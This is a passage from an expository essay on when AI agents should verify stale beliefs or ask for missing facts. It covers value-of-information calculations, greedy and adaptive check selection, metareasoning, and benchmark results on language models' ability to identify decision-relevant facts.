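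Always checking is therefore a shortcut to the answer the expected value rule would give, and it works across a wide range of probabilities that a belief is out of date. An agent that can't tell whether a phone number has a 2% or an 80% chance of being out of date should look it up either way. The shortcut is less useful for premises that almost never change, the sort Gärdenfors had in mind, because checking them is worthwhile only if a stale belief would do great harm.

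The formulas also assume a fixed time for the check. Testing a premise just before use gives the most current answer, but it can leave the agent with poor alternatives. In *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, Boutilier uses the example of a route from A through B to C, where the road from B to C may be closed. A driver who learns this at B must take whatever detour starts there, but might avoid B entirely after learning it at A. Checking at B is worth the chance of a closure multiplied by the difference between taking that detour and running into the closure. If the detour from B is nearly as good as the other road from A, the driver can wait until B to check. A jam seen hours ahead may also have cleared by the time the driver arrives. Boutilier concludes that the effort of monitoring every precondition can outweigh the benefit, partly because some failures hardly affect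 the plan. For the migration, an early check could be worth more than the 37.4 calculated for a check tonight, because if the agent found a bad backup in the afternoon, someone might have time to make another.

### When premises are numerous or hard to list

Verifying a conclusion is worthwhile only if it takes much less work than solving the problem again, and for some conclusions it doesn't. Ren and Zhang simulated 5,000 settings in which an answer depended on one fact, on the top of a list or on many facts together. When one fact settled the answer, the average amount of work was 6.04 for verifying and 11.49 for solving again. When the answer depended on many facts, both averaged 11.52, because checking every input took as much work as computing the answer. To recheck the total of a year's payments, an agent should therefore add them up again.

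A more serious objection is that someone has to list the premises. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for agents that rejoin a shared project after an absence, acknowledges that an agent will accept stale information if the list leaves out a dependency, and discard good information if the checks are too broad. Longer absences also make the task harder. On one set of tests, the system scored 73% after short absences and 43% after long ones, when it also processed roughly twice as much text per task.

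In StaleWorld, people wrote the rules for building certificates, one kind of task at a time. For the 87 tasks without such rules, the basic method had nothing to check, and its accuracy after a change was 0.552, the same as with no memory. Ren and Zhang instead have the language model write the verifier itself. After solving a task, the model uses up to two leftover calls to write a short program that tests the premises of what it just did. The surrounding software runs this program in a copy of the apps and rejects it if it tries to change any data, runs for more than 15 seconds, makes fewer than two queries or uses too many resources compared with solving the task again.

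The model produced an acceptable verifier for 54 of the 87 tasks. Accuracy after a change was 0.559, about two more successes in 261 attempts than with no memory, so almost all of the benefit was a 23% lower cost per success. Retrieval's accuracy on the same tasks was 0.368. The verifiers rejected 34 of the 37 conclusions that changes had invalidated. In the other three cases, the model had left out a premise.

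With a miss rate of 3 in 37 and the costs used above, verifying would beat solving afresh only when the chance of a change was below about 52%, instead of 90%. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the limit would be about 10%. The count is too small to give an accurate miss rate, but in general, the more harm a stale belief would do, the less an agent should rely on a list of premises that might be incomplete.

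Checking premises before every action suits software development because an agent can easily reread the code. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends treating a retrieved memory as a hypothesis until the agent has rechecked it against the live environment, and points to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can search and read the current files as it works. GitHub (2026), a code-hosting company, built a similar check into the memory of its Copilot agents. Each memory cites the lines of code that support it, and the software prompts the agent to read those lines before using the memory. In one example, a memory records that a version number must match in three files and cites each of them. If a developer later added the number to a fourth file, all three citations would still be correct, but the rule would be incomplete.

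GitHub planted false memories whose citations pointed to irrelevant or missing code, and reports that the agents consistently found the contradictions. GitHub also ran a trial in which developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had the memory and 83% when it didn't. The trial didn't test memory without checking, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from checking.

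Copilot also deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days, according to GitHub's documentation, and may restart the count when an agent successfully checks and uses the memory. For memories of a user's preferences, which no line of code can confirm, the documentation says Copilot judges for itself whether the preference still applies. The migrating agent has a similar problem with traffic. It can query the latest forecast, but no live system has a record of future traffic.

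## Choosing checks one after another

An agent could use any of the four rules to score its beliefs, then check them from the highest score down until its budget ran out. This works only if the result of one check doesn't affect what the other checks are worth. In the migration example, the backup check is worth 37.4 and the traffic check 3, so an agent with two checks would test the backup and then look up the traffic forecast. But the backup result already settles whether to go ahead, so the forecast can't help. The agent should check the backup and leave its second check unused.

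### The loop and when to stop it

The alternative is to choose checks one at a time. This is active information acquisition, and it runs as a loop:

1. Estimate what each available check is worth, given everything the agent has learned so far.
2. Make the check with the highest value after subtracting its cost.
3. Revise the agent's beliefs in light of the result.
4. Go back to step 1, or take the best action if no remaining check is worth its cost.

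The hard part of choosing checks in sequence is valuing a check that might lead to others. An agent using the one-step rule values each check as if it were the last before acting, while an agent that plans ahead also counts the later checks that a result might make worthwhile.

Suppose the migrating agent can't test the backup tonight but can still check traffic and the licence price.

| What the agent knows | Value of "go" | Value of a traffic check | Value of a price check |
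|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Traffic will be low | 40 | – | 0 |
| Traffic will be high | −10 | – | 5 |

The price check is worth nothing at the start but 5 once the agent knows that traffic will be high. Going ahead is then worth 10 if the price is unchanged and −30 if it has changed, so the answer decides what the agent should do. (Ask2Decide, a test of language models discussed in the next section, includes facts like this, whose importance depends on other facts.)

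The best plan is to check traffic first and go ahead if it will be low. Otherwise, the agent checks the price and goes ahead only if it is unchanged. This gains 4.5, as much as checking both facts every time, but needs 1.3 checks on average instead of 2. Checking the price first would also gain 4.5, but it would take 1.5 checks on average, because the agent would need the traffic forecast on the half of nights when the price had changed.

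If each check costs 3.2, an agent using the one-step rule checks nothing, because the traffic check is worth only 3. The two-step plan gains 4.5 on average and costs 4.16, for a net gain of 0.34. Committing to both checks in advance would cost 6.4 for the same gain. In this example, the one-step rule gives the wrong answer only if each check costs between 3 and about 3.46, and the resulting loss is never more than 0.6.

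### How far ahead to look

The one-step rule can do much worse when several results have to agree before the agent should change its mind. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) treat the sequence of checks as a decision problem in which the agent can use more computation to get another result, or stop and act. They report that the one-step rule "has a tendency to stop too early".

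One of their examples amounts to a choice between two tools. The first succeeds half the time. The second succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with even odds, and the agent can pay for practice runs to find out which. If a success is worth 100, a single practice run is worth about 2.8, because the agent will choose the second tool if the run succeeds. An agent using the one-step rule stops after that run, because one more could only strengthen the case for the tool it already prefers or return the agent to even odds, so by itself the extra run has no value.

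If practice runs use few resources, the agent should continue until successes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse. This takes 3.6 runs on average and is worth 5. After subtracting 0.5 for each run, the longer plan is worth 3.2, compared with 2.3 for a single run.

Hay and colleagues also prove that whenever the rule calls for another check, the best plan does too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. They show that an agent can trust the rule when it says to stop if it would also say to stop in every situation that further checks could lead to. This condition holds once the migrating agent knows that the backup is complete, because no other result could then make a check worthwhile. It fails when the agent can't test the backup and checks cost 3.2, because learning that traffic is high would make the price check worth 5.

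Another of their results is that the average number of checks in a good plan is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a check. When the migrating agent has no access to the backup, perfect information is worth 4.5 and a check costs 3.2, so the agent should average no more than 1.4 checks, and the best plan averages 1.3.

In a particular case, the agent may still be right to spend more than the information could ever be worth. Knowing which kind of tool it has is worth about 8.3. If successes and failures alternate for 18 runs, the agent has spent 9 and is back at even odds. It can't recover the 9, and another run is worth as much as it was at the start, so it should continue. Sequences this long are rare, but no fixed limit on the number of checks would be right for every case. If the agent can repeat unreliable tests, the earlier limit of 37.4 on checking before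 the migration likewise applies only to average spending.

### Why a belief has no fixed score

Hay and colleagues show that an agent can't always choose the best check by giving each belief a score that depends only on that belief and checking the one with the highest score. In their example, the agent must choose one of three options. Option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with even odds in each case. The value of option C is known. The agent can learn the value of A or B, but each check reduces its payoff by 0.2. The table gives the net gain from starting with each check and then continuing in the best way, for two possible values of C.

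| Value of option C | Net gain if the agent checks A first | Net gain if the agent checks B first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.1375 | 0.2 |

When C is worth 0, learning that B is worth only 0.25 would not by itself change the agent's choice, because B would still look better than the others. Checking A first is more useful, since A might turn out to be worth 1.5, more than B's average of 1. When C is worth 1, the agent can switch to C if B turns out to be worth only 0.25, so checking B becomes the better first check, even though A and B are the same as before.

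This is a problem for any rule that scores each belief by its own age or uncertainty. An agent could still use such a score to shortlist checks, but it has to compare the current options before choosing one.

### Planning under partial observation

In principle, an agent can find the best plan by working backwards from the end. Its situation at any moment is a set of beliefs *b*. It can act now, or pay *c* for a check that will leave it with a new set of beliefs *b′*. The value of being in situation *b* is the better of the two:

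*V*(*b*) = max { best expected payoff from acting now, best over checks of [ average *V*(*b′*) − *c* ] }

The agent first values the situations in which it has nothing left to check and can only act. It then values the situations one check earlier, and so on back to the present. For example, the agent needs to know that the price check is worth 5 after news of high traffic before it can value the traffic check correctly. AI researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, because the agent plans without seeing the full state of the world.

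The number of situations grows quickly with the number of beliefs. If every belief is either true or false and every check is perfect, each belief is unchecked, confirmed or refuted, so *n* beliefs produce 3*ⁿ* situations. There are 9 for the two beliefs about traffic and the licence price, 59,049 for ten beliefs, and about 3.5 billion for twenty. General-purpose POMDP methods scale even worse. Krause and Guestrin (2014) point out in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that the number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of uncertain facts, and that the computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the number of states.

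They found an efficient way to calculate the best plan when the facts form a chain, with each linked directly only to its neighbours. Readings from one sensor over a day roughly form such a chain. In a test with sensors in a building, one reading per sensor per day was nearly as useful as continuous sensing, and the network's batteries could last three times as long without much loss. But finding the best plan becomes "wildly intractable" when the links between facts are slightly more complicated, such as those between several related sensors. Even calculating the value of one set of checks can be very hard when many signals depend on a single hidden cause.

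### When the best next check is good enough

An agent that can't calculate the best plan can be greedy, which means always making the check that adds the most value now. This is provably close to the best choice if checks have diminishing returns. The mathematical term is *submodularity*. Let *F*(*A*) be the value of making a set of checks *A*. Then *F* is submodular if, for every larger set *B* that contains *A*, and every check *x* outside *B*,

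*F*(*A* with *x*) − *F*(*A*) ≥ *F*(*B* with *x*) − *F*(*B*)

In other words, a check never adds more after other checks than it would have added before them.

Suppose an agent can make *k* checks, and let the gap be the difference between its gain so far and the gain from the best possible set of *k*. If returns diminish and extra checks never reduce the gain, at least one check from the best set would close at least 1/*k* of the gap. The greedy choice, which is the check that adds the most, closes at least as much. After *k* greedy checks, the gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/*k*)*ᵏ* of the best possible gain. This limit is 25% for two checks, about 30% for three, and never more than 37%, so a greedy agent gets at least 63% of the best possible gain.

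Value of information often lacks this property. Krause and Guestrin show this with an agent that can label an item as one of two equally likely types or leave it unlabelled. A correct label is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −3, and no label is worth 0. The agent has two independent tests, each correct three quarters of the time. After one test, labelling the item is worth 3/4 − 3 × 1/4 = 0, so one test has no value. With two tests, the agent can label the item when they agree and leave it unlabelled when they disagree. Both tests are right with probability 9/16 and both are wrong with probability 1/16, so the pair is worth 9/16 − 3 × 1/16 = 6/16. The second test adds more value than the first, and an agent using the one-step rule would run neither if each test reduced its payoff even slightly.

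In the migration, returns diminish when a traffic check follows a backup check and increase when a price check follows a traffic check.

Information gain has diminishing returns in more cases than value of information does. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, show that information gain has diminishing returns whenever the observations are independent of each other once the hidden facts are known, as with several noisy sensors measuring the same temperatures. In other cases, returns can increase. If a light is on exactly when one of two switches is up and the other is down, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down, seeing one switch provides no information about the light, but seeing both shows whether it is on. Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to how much the agent learns and doesn't account for what is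 at stake.

### Diminishing returns when results arrive one at a time

The 63% guarantee applies to a set of checks chosen in advance. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends it to agents that see each result before choosing the next check. This requires a stricter condition, that no possible result can raise the expected gain from a remaining check. If that holds, and extra checks never reduce the expected total, a greedy agent gets at least 63% of the value of the best adaptive plan with the same number of checks. An agent with only rough estimates of the gains still gets at least 39% if it always picks a check with at least half the gain of the best one.

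The example with two independent copies of the backup shows why the adaptive condition is harder to meet. Checking either copy first is worth 27. If that copy is good, the second check is worth nothing. If it is corrupt, the second check is worth 0.8 × 65 = 52, because without it the agent would wait. On average the second check adds 0.2 × 52 = 10.4, which is less than 27, so returns diminish when the agent chooses both checks in advance. The adaptive condition still fails, because finding the first copy corrupt raises the value of the second check from 27 to 52.

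Adaptive submodularity also reduces computation. If the value of a check can only fall, an old estimate is an upper limit on its current value. The agent can keep the old estimates in a sorted list, recalculate the top one, and stop if it is still the highest. On two sensor problems, Golovin and Krause found that this made the greedy method about 4 to 40 times as fast. If the property doesn't hold, an agent using this shortcut could make a serious mistake by recording the price check as worth 0 at the start and never recalculating it, even after learning that traffic would be high.

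When the value of information is far from having diminishing returns, there may be no good shortcut. Golovin and Krause describe "treasure hunting" problems, in which groups of items jointly encode the location of a prize but each item reveals little by itself. Under standard assumptions about computing, no efficient method can guarantee more than a tiny fraction of the best plan's value in every such problem. One partial remedy is to replace the value of information with a substitute measure that does have diminishing returns, and choose each check greedily by that measure. *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information* (2017) applies this approach to interactive troubleshooting.

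An agent with a short list of checks can take a simpler precaution by estimating the value of pairs of checks as well as single ones. Twenty checks make only 190 pairs. This would find the two noisy tests, the two switches, and the combination of traffic and price, but it would miss cases that need three results.

### What it costs to choose a check

Looking further ahead takes time, which the agent could use for something else. According to Hay and colleagues, Matheson noted in 1968 that choosing which calculations to make can be analysed like any other decision. Matheson reused Howard's example of a company bidding for a contract, with the payoffs now in millions of dollars. If the company bids without investigating further, its expected profit is $281,250. It can build a prototype to learn exactly what the work will cost, or pay for a full analysis, which shows only whether the cost is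 likely to be high or low. It can also run a cheaper simulation that draws a few random samples from the model behind the full analysis.

| What the company does first | Expected profit before paying for it | Price | Expected profit after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $281,250 | – | $281,250 |
| Builds the prototype | $291,667 | $20,000 | $271,667 |
| Does the full analysis | $284,722 | $3,000 | $281,722 |
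| Simulates three samples | $283,520 | $1,450 | $282,070 |

Three samples are best. A fourth would add $310 to the expected profit but cost $350.

The migrating agent can use the same reasoning to decide whether to estimate its odds more precisely. Suppose the backup check costs 15, and the agent considers a 1% and a 7% chance of a bad backup equally likely. It could find out which is right by studying old logs. At 1%, it should go ahead without checking, which is worth 55. At 7%, it should check, which is worth 45.45 after the cost. These average 50.2, compared with 47.4 if it checks the backup now, so studying the logs is worth about 2.8. If the backup check cost only 5, the agent should make it at either probability, and more precise odds would be worth nothing.

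Russell and Wefald developed this idea for computer programs. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the *value of a computation* as the expected improvement in the decision from doing the computation and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. Unlike a check, a computation brings in no new evidence, but the same stopping rule applies. The program should act when no computation has positive value.

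Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used the one-step rule to choose which positions a program should examine in the board game Othello. They showed that the rule's assumption was "untenable in general", yet their program soundly beat a standard search method that examined many more positions. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) reports results for an improved version. The program won six of eight games against a standard search six moves deep, while examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million, a roughly sixtyfold saving. Eight games are too few to show how much better it played. Much of the saving came from ignoring positions that could not change which move looked best, and the agent has the same reason not to check the licence price.

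### The regress objection

If an agent should calculate which check to make, it seemingly should also calculate whether *that* calculation is worth making, and so on without end. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) states this objection formally. An agent that deducts the resources used to choose a plan from the plan's value has a new problem to solve. Solving it also uses resources, which the agent must deduct in turn. The paper concludes that reasoning about reasoning can't give an adequate account of rationality for agents with limited resources.

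In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian accept much of this. They point out that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original decision, so an agent that tried to do it perfectly each time could use up its time before acting. They propose judging the agent's whole program instead of each act of deliberation. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. Such a program can choose computations by a quick, imperfect method without justifying the method each time, because a designer has compared the programs beforehand. Russell and Wefald's technique of working out parts of the reasoning in advance is a step in this direction, although Russell and Subramanian see no reason to suppose that its approximations are optimal.

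The designer also has limited time, so the reply doesn't remove the cost of deciding how to decide. It spreads that cost over many decisions. If checks cost 3.2 and the agent can't test the backup, planning two steps ahead gains only 0.34 per night. This would not repay much thought on a single night, but over a thousand similar nights it would add up to 340. A developer could do the calculation once and give the agent a short policy:

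- Test the backup if possible, and go ahead only if it is complete.
- If the backup can't be tested, check traffic, and go ahead if it will be low.
- If traffic will be high, check the price, and go ahead only if it is unchanged.

The agent can follow this policy without calculating anything, but it is right only for the numbers used to work it out. If each check cost 3.5 instead of 3.2, an agent that couldn't test the backup should go ahead without checking anything.

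## Can language-model agents tell which missing facts matter?

So far, the migrating agent has worked from a table of odds and losses. An agent built on a language model usually has to estimate these figures itself, and many of its estimates will be poor. In this example, though, the agent can make large errors and still choose the right check.

### How accurate the estimates must be

Suppose a perfect check of the backup costs 5, and let *p* be the chance that the backup is incomplete. Going ahead and waiting are equally good when *p* is 6.5%. Below that, the check saves an average of 935 when the backup is bad, and above it, the check gains an average of 65 when the backup is good. Its value is therefore

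935 × *p* for *p* up to 6.5%, and 65 × (1 − *p*) after that.

This is more than 5 for any *p* between about 0.5% and 92%. The next table shows what happens when the true chance is 4% but the agent believes it is something else.

| Agent's estimate of *p* | Value it gives the check | What it does | Loss caused by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 3.74 | goes ahead unchecked | 32.4 |
| 1% | 9.35 | checks | 0 |
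| 4% | 37.4 | checks | 0 |
| 40% | 39 | checks | 0 |
| 95% | 3.25 | waits, unchecked | 57.4 |

The agent can underestimate the chance by a factor of seven or overestimate it by a factor of twenty without harm. It has similar room for error about the size of the loss. At a 4% chance, the check is worth doing if a bad backup would lose more than 190, and the actual loss would be 1,000.

Two moderate underestimates can combine into a serious one. An agent that underestimates only the chance, putting it at 1%, will still check, and so will one that underestimates only the loss, putting it at 500. An agent that makes both errors values the check at 4.35 and skips it.

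Errors about minor beliefs do less damage. If the agent can't test the backup and puts the chance of high traffic at 60% when it is 30%, it will value a traffic check at 6 when the check is worth 3. If it then spends 5 on the check, it loses only 2. Rough estimates are therefore good enough for most of this decision, and the main risk is that the agent will dismiss a rare but damaging failure.

Agents often receive probabilities in words. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), language models interpret both positive and negative probability phrases as higher chances than people do. If an engineer's note says a backup is "unlikely" to be bad, a model will tend to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error. If the note says the backup is "likely" to be good, the model will be too confident in it.

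### Early tests of finding a missing fact

An agent can estimate the odds that a backup is bad only if it has thought of the backup, and it must also see that a bad backup would change its plan. Early tests covered only part of this. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that each lacked one fact and asked them to pick, from a list, a question that would supply it. The best models of the time scored over 90% on school maths but below 50% on logic puzzles and on planning how to stack blocks. Being able to solve a problem was not enough to pick the right question, since a model's score hardly changed when the test included only logic puzzles it could solve with the missing fact restored.

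Those models are old, and training can improve the skill, as *When and What to Ask* (2026) found on the maths problems. But newer models still often fail to notice that they should ask. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) tested web-searching agents on ambiguous requests. Prompting ten models to look for ambiguity made them much better at detecting it, but raised their average accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

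In QuestBench, a fact is either needed or not. An agent that can check only a few facts has a harder problem, because it must choose among many that all seem relevant to the plan.

### Facts that matter and facts that only sound as if they do

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a test of this problem with 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. In one task, the agent plans a morning's rides for two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. The agent's records list 11:40 as the latest return time for vehicle 1, but today the vehicle has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't affect the best plan.

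Tang and colleagues call the fact about vehicle 2 a *twin*. An agent that asks about everything will learn twins and relevant facts at the same rate, while an agent that thinks about its plan should learn relevant facts at a higher rate than twins. The tasks contain 235 hidden facts, including 95 twins.

Each task runs as follows:

1. An operator, who knows the hidden facts, sends a short request that mentions none of them.
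2. The agent asks questions, runs an optimisation program (a solver) if it wants to, and submits a plan. The operator can send at most 15 messages.
3. A judge scores the plan against the true facts. The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. In between, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one.
4. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice. The judge scores the last version separately.

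The operator answers only questions about particular objects, such as a vehicle or a road. Otherwise the agent could ask whether there were any other constraints and receive the whole list.

A solver also calculates how much each hidden fact matters. For a fact *h*, the regret is

min over plans of max { loss if *h* is true, loss if *h* is false }

The regret is the loss that even the safest plan might suffer if the agent has to commit without knowing *h*. It is zero when the same plan is best either way. In a task about blending ingredients for sweets, for example, a higher price for glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but, like the exchange rate in the migration example, doesn't change the best choice. Its regret is therefore zero once the agent knows the other facts. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

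### What the models asked about

To find out how real operators answer, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would correct it in 43% of their replies. A language model simply prompted to play the operator left it out in 7%. The researchers then adjusted a simulated operator to behave more like the people and used it to test four models on all the tasks. The losses here are for the first plan, before any feedback.

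| Model | Questions per task | Loss when it had to ask | Loss when given every fact | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol solved these problems almost perfectly when given all the facts, but when it had to ask for them, its first plan was unworkable on 58% of the tasks. Of the four models, GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. The other three showed a weak preference for relevant facts, learning 39–52% of them and 32–41% of their irrelevant twins. If a task had equal numbers of each, about 56% of the facts GPT-6.1 Sol learned would be relevant, compared with 50% for an agent choosing blindly.

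Even this preference is uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol's 95% intervals overlap considerably, at 42% to 63% for relevant facts and 30% to 53% for twins. Operators sometimes volunteered a fact, but the gaps were similar, at 5 to 12 points, when only the facts that a model had asked about were counted.

On 17 large tasks that involved tracking many flights, ships or clients, the preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins, even though it asked 11.2 questions per task. Its loss on these tasks was 0.88, compared with 0.07 when it had every fact. On the easiest tasks, where it only had to choose from a short list of plans, its loss was 0.18 after 3.3 questions. This fits the idea that the models struggle to work out how a fact would affect a plan, since that is much harder with hundreds of objects than with six or seven candidate plans. But the results don't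 show whether the models misjudged which facts mattered or never tried to work that out.

Feedback removed much of the difference in loss between models that were good at asking questions and models that were bad at it. After rejections and revisions, losses for the three models that asked regularly fell from between 0.60 and 0.82 to between 0.42 and 0.45. GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost no questions, improved from 0.98 to 0.62. An agent migrating data would not get a second attempt, because its first plan may already have destroyed the data.

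The simulated operator doesn't seem to explain the main result. People answered the questions on 22 of the tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still produced an unworkable first plan in 33% of sessions, compared with 6% when it had the full facts from the start. The rule against general questions may matter more. A real dispatcher would probably answer "Is anything unusual today?", so the test is harder than some conversations. The test more closely resembles querying live systems, where an agent learns only about what it looks up.

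### Facts whose importance depends on other facts

The vehicle task shows why an agent can't rank its questions once and then ask them in that order. Tang and colleagues calculated each fact's regret twice, first for an agent that knows only the records and then for one that knows all the other hidden facts.

| Hidden fact | Regret knowing only the records | Regret knowing all the other facts |
|---|---|---|
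| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 (the twin) | 0 | 0 |

At the start, if the agent doesn't know when vehicle 1 has to return, even the safest plan could turn out about 35% longer than necessary. Once the agent knows everything else, there is a plan within 0.7% of the best whether or not the vehicle has to return early. By contrast, not knowing the ride limit makes no difference to an agent that has only the records, but it could leave an agent that knows the other facts with a plan 14% longer than necessary.

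The value of checking the licence price changed in the same way as the value of checking the ride limit. It was zero at first and 5 once the agent knew that traffic would be high. An agent that asks about vehicle 1 first should reconsider the ride limit after each answer, even if it had good reason to ignore the limit earlier.

This also affects how to read the percentages in the main results. Tang and colleagues count a fact as relevant if either regret is above zero, and they weight all relevant facts equally. The largest regret in the test is 0.836, but one relevant fact has a regret of only 0.003. A model that learns half of the relevant facts could therefore have learned most of the important ones or very few. The losses from the models' first plans don't have this problem, and they show that the models missed a lot that mattered.

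### Why regret is not the value of a check

The regret in Ask2Decide is a worst case, so it ignores how likely each fact is to be true. In the migration example, suppose the agent has recorded all three beliefs as true. If the backup is actually bad, going ahead loses 900 compared with waiting. If it is complete, waiting gives up 100. Waiting therefore has the smaller worst-case loss, and the regret for the backup is 100 in the migration's units.

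The backup's regret is still 100 even if the chance of a bad backup is one in a million, although checking it would then be worth almost nothing. Traffic would have a regret of zero whatever the other facts were, because going ahead is right if and only if the backup is complete. Yet checking traffic is worth 3 to an agent that can't test the backup.

Every hidden fact in Ask2Decide is true. An agent would therefore lose marks if it sensibly skipped a question because the answer was very unlikely to change the plan, and the unlikely answer turned out to be right. The test measures whether agents can tell which facts would change a plan, but it can't show whether they would dismiss a rare but serious failure, for instance by estimating its probability at 0.4% when it is really 4%.

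### A second test with fewer distractions

Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a related skill in *Ask Before You Optimize* and also found that models often proceed without important facts. Each of their 100 cases describes a business problem with some of its rules missing, such as whether a courier has to return to the starting point. The agent has to ask a simulated user for the missing rules before anyone turns the description into mathematics. The best of the four models tested, Claude Opus 4.8, found all the important rules in 58% of attempts, and the others did so in 43% to 51%.

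The cases had fewer than two missing rules on average and no twins. A model could do well by asking about everything, so the test mostly measures how thoroughly an agent asks, not whether it can choose what to ask. Thoroughness did help DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose success rate rose from 51% to 68% when Ge and colleagues had it keep a running list of gaps and offer the user multiple-choice answers. The model also asked 10 questions per case instead of 2.4, which might be too many for an agent with a small budget.

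With open questions, the same method raised the success rate only from 47% to 54%. The model usually signaled that it was ready to proceed, but in 40.6% of attempts it did so too early. An agent using the one-step rule also tends to stop too early, for a reason that can be calculated, but this model may have stopped because it hadn't detected that anything was missing.

### Whether models know what their own choices depend on

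An agent might find the beliefs worth checking by asking itself what its decision depends on, but this works only if its answer is accurate. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested four small models, each with and without extended reasoning. Each model chose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety and two other attributes. It then named the attribute that had mattered most.

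Freedman and Toni compared these reports with the models' behaviour. They fitted a formula to each model's choices on 400 problems, giving every attribute a weight, and used it to predict the model's choices on 100 new ones. The formulas predicted the choice 80.4% of the time, so the models were choosing fairly consistently. But the attribute a model named had the most influence in its formula only 61% of the time.

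Some of these mismatches are harmless, because two attributes can matter almost equally. The model's report disagreed with the formula 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where one attribute stood out most clearly.

The formula could be wrong about what drove a choice, so the researchers also removed attributes and asked the model again. In 314 cases where the model's report and the formula disagreed, removing the formula's attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, and removing the attribute the model had named changed it 36% of the time. An agent that used its one check on the belief it named would often check the less important one.

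The models were good at ruling out irrelevant attributes. When one of the drug attributes was the thickness of the border on the label, they named it the most important less than 0.5% of the time. They had trouble ranking attributes that were all relevant to the decision, and Ask2Decide's twins cause the same kind of trouble.

A more direct test is to ask a model what would have to change for it to decide differently. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had models predict, for instance, whether someone of a given age and education earned over $50,000, then name the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. Only 36% of the changes they named reversed it. When asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models succeeded 97% of the time, but they usually proposed much larger changes than necessary. An agent that wrongly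 expects a small change to reverse its decision will think its plan is more fragile than it is, and may waste checks on small deviations that would not affect it.

Other evidence is more favourable:

- Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave an observer a model's explanation of one decision and asked it to predict the model's decision on a similar case. Across 18 models, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the observer's errors. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were badly misleading.
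- Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to choose according to hidden weights and found that they could then report those weights. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives the correlations between reported and actual weights as 0.54 and 0.50, but points out that the training might have taught the models a fact about themselves instead of an ability to observe their own decisions.
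- *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at naming edits that really change their decisions. However, one way of prompting for explanations made them look more human and less accurate.

A model's account of its own reasons is therefore useful for listing beliefs to check, but it isn't reliable enough to choose between them. Changing an input and running the decision again, as in sensitivity analysis, is a better guide. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this for thousands of odd behaviours. In 26 of 30 attempts at one task, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of numbers a piece of code would return. Few people would list the names of inputs among the premises of that answer, but when the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error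 once in 30 attempts.

These experiments all concern information the model already had. Judging whether a missing fact matters is harder, because the agent has to imagine the possible answers before it can see whether any of them would change its choice.

### Relevant facts are not always useful ones

If an agent can't rank facts by their effect on the decision, it might settle for the ones that concern the decision's stated criteria. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, tested a version of this rule for deciding what a group of agents should remember from a discussion. (How agents divide checks among memories they already hold is a matter for the next section.)

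In one of 60 test scenarios, a hospital is choosing a scanner supplier on price, electrical safety and speed of repairs. One supplier has passed every safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Both facts are relevant, and an agent that remembers only the first may choose the wrong supplier without believing anything false. Each scenario has five facts that support the right option, three that are true but favour a wrong one, and four that have nothing to do with the criteria. A language model makes the final choice from a memory with room for only some of these facts.

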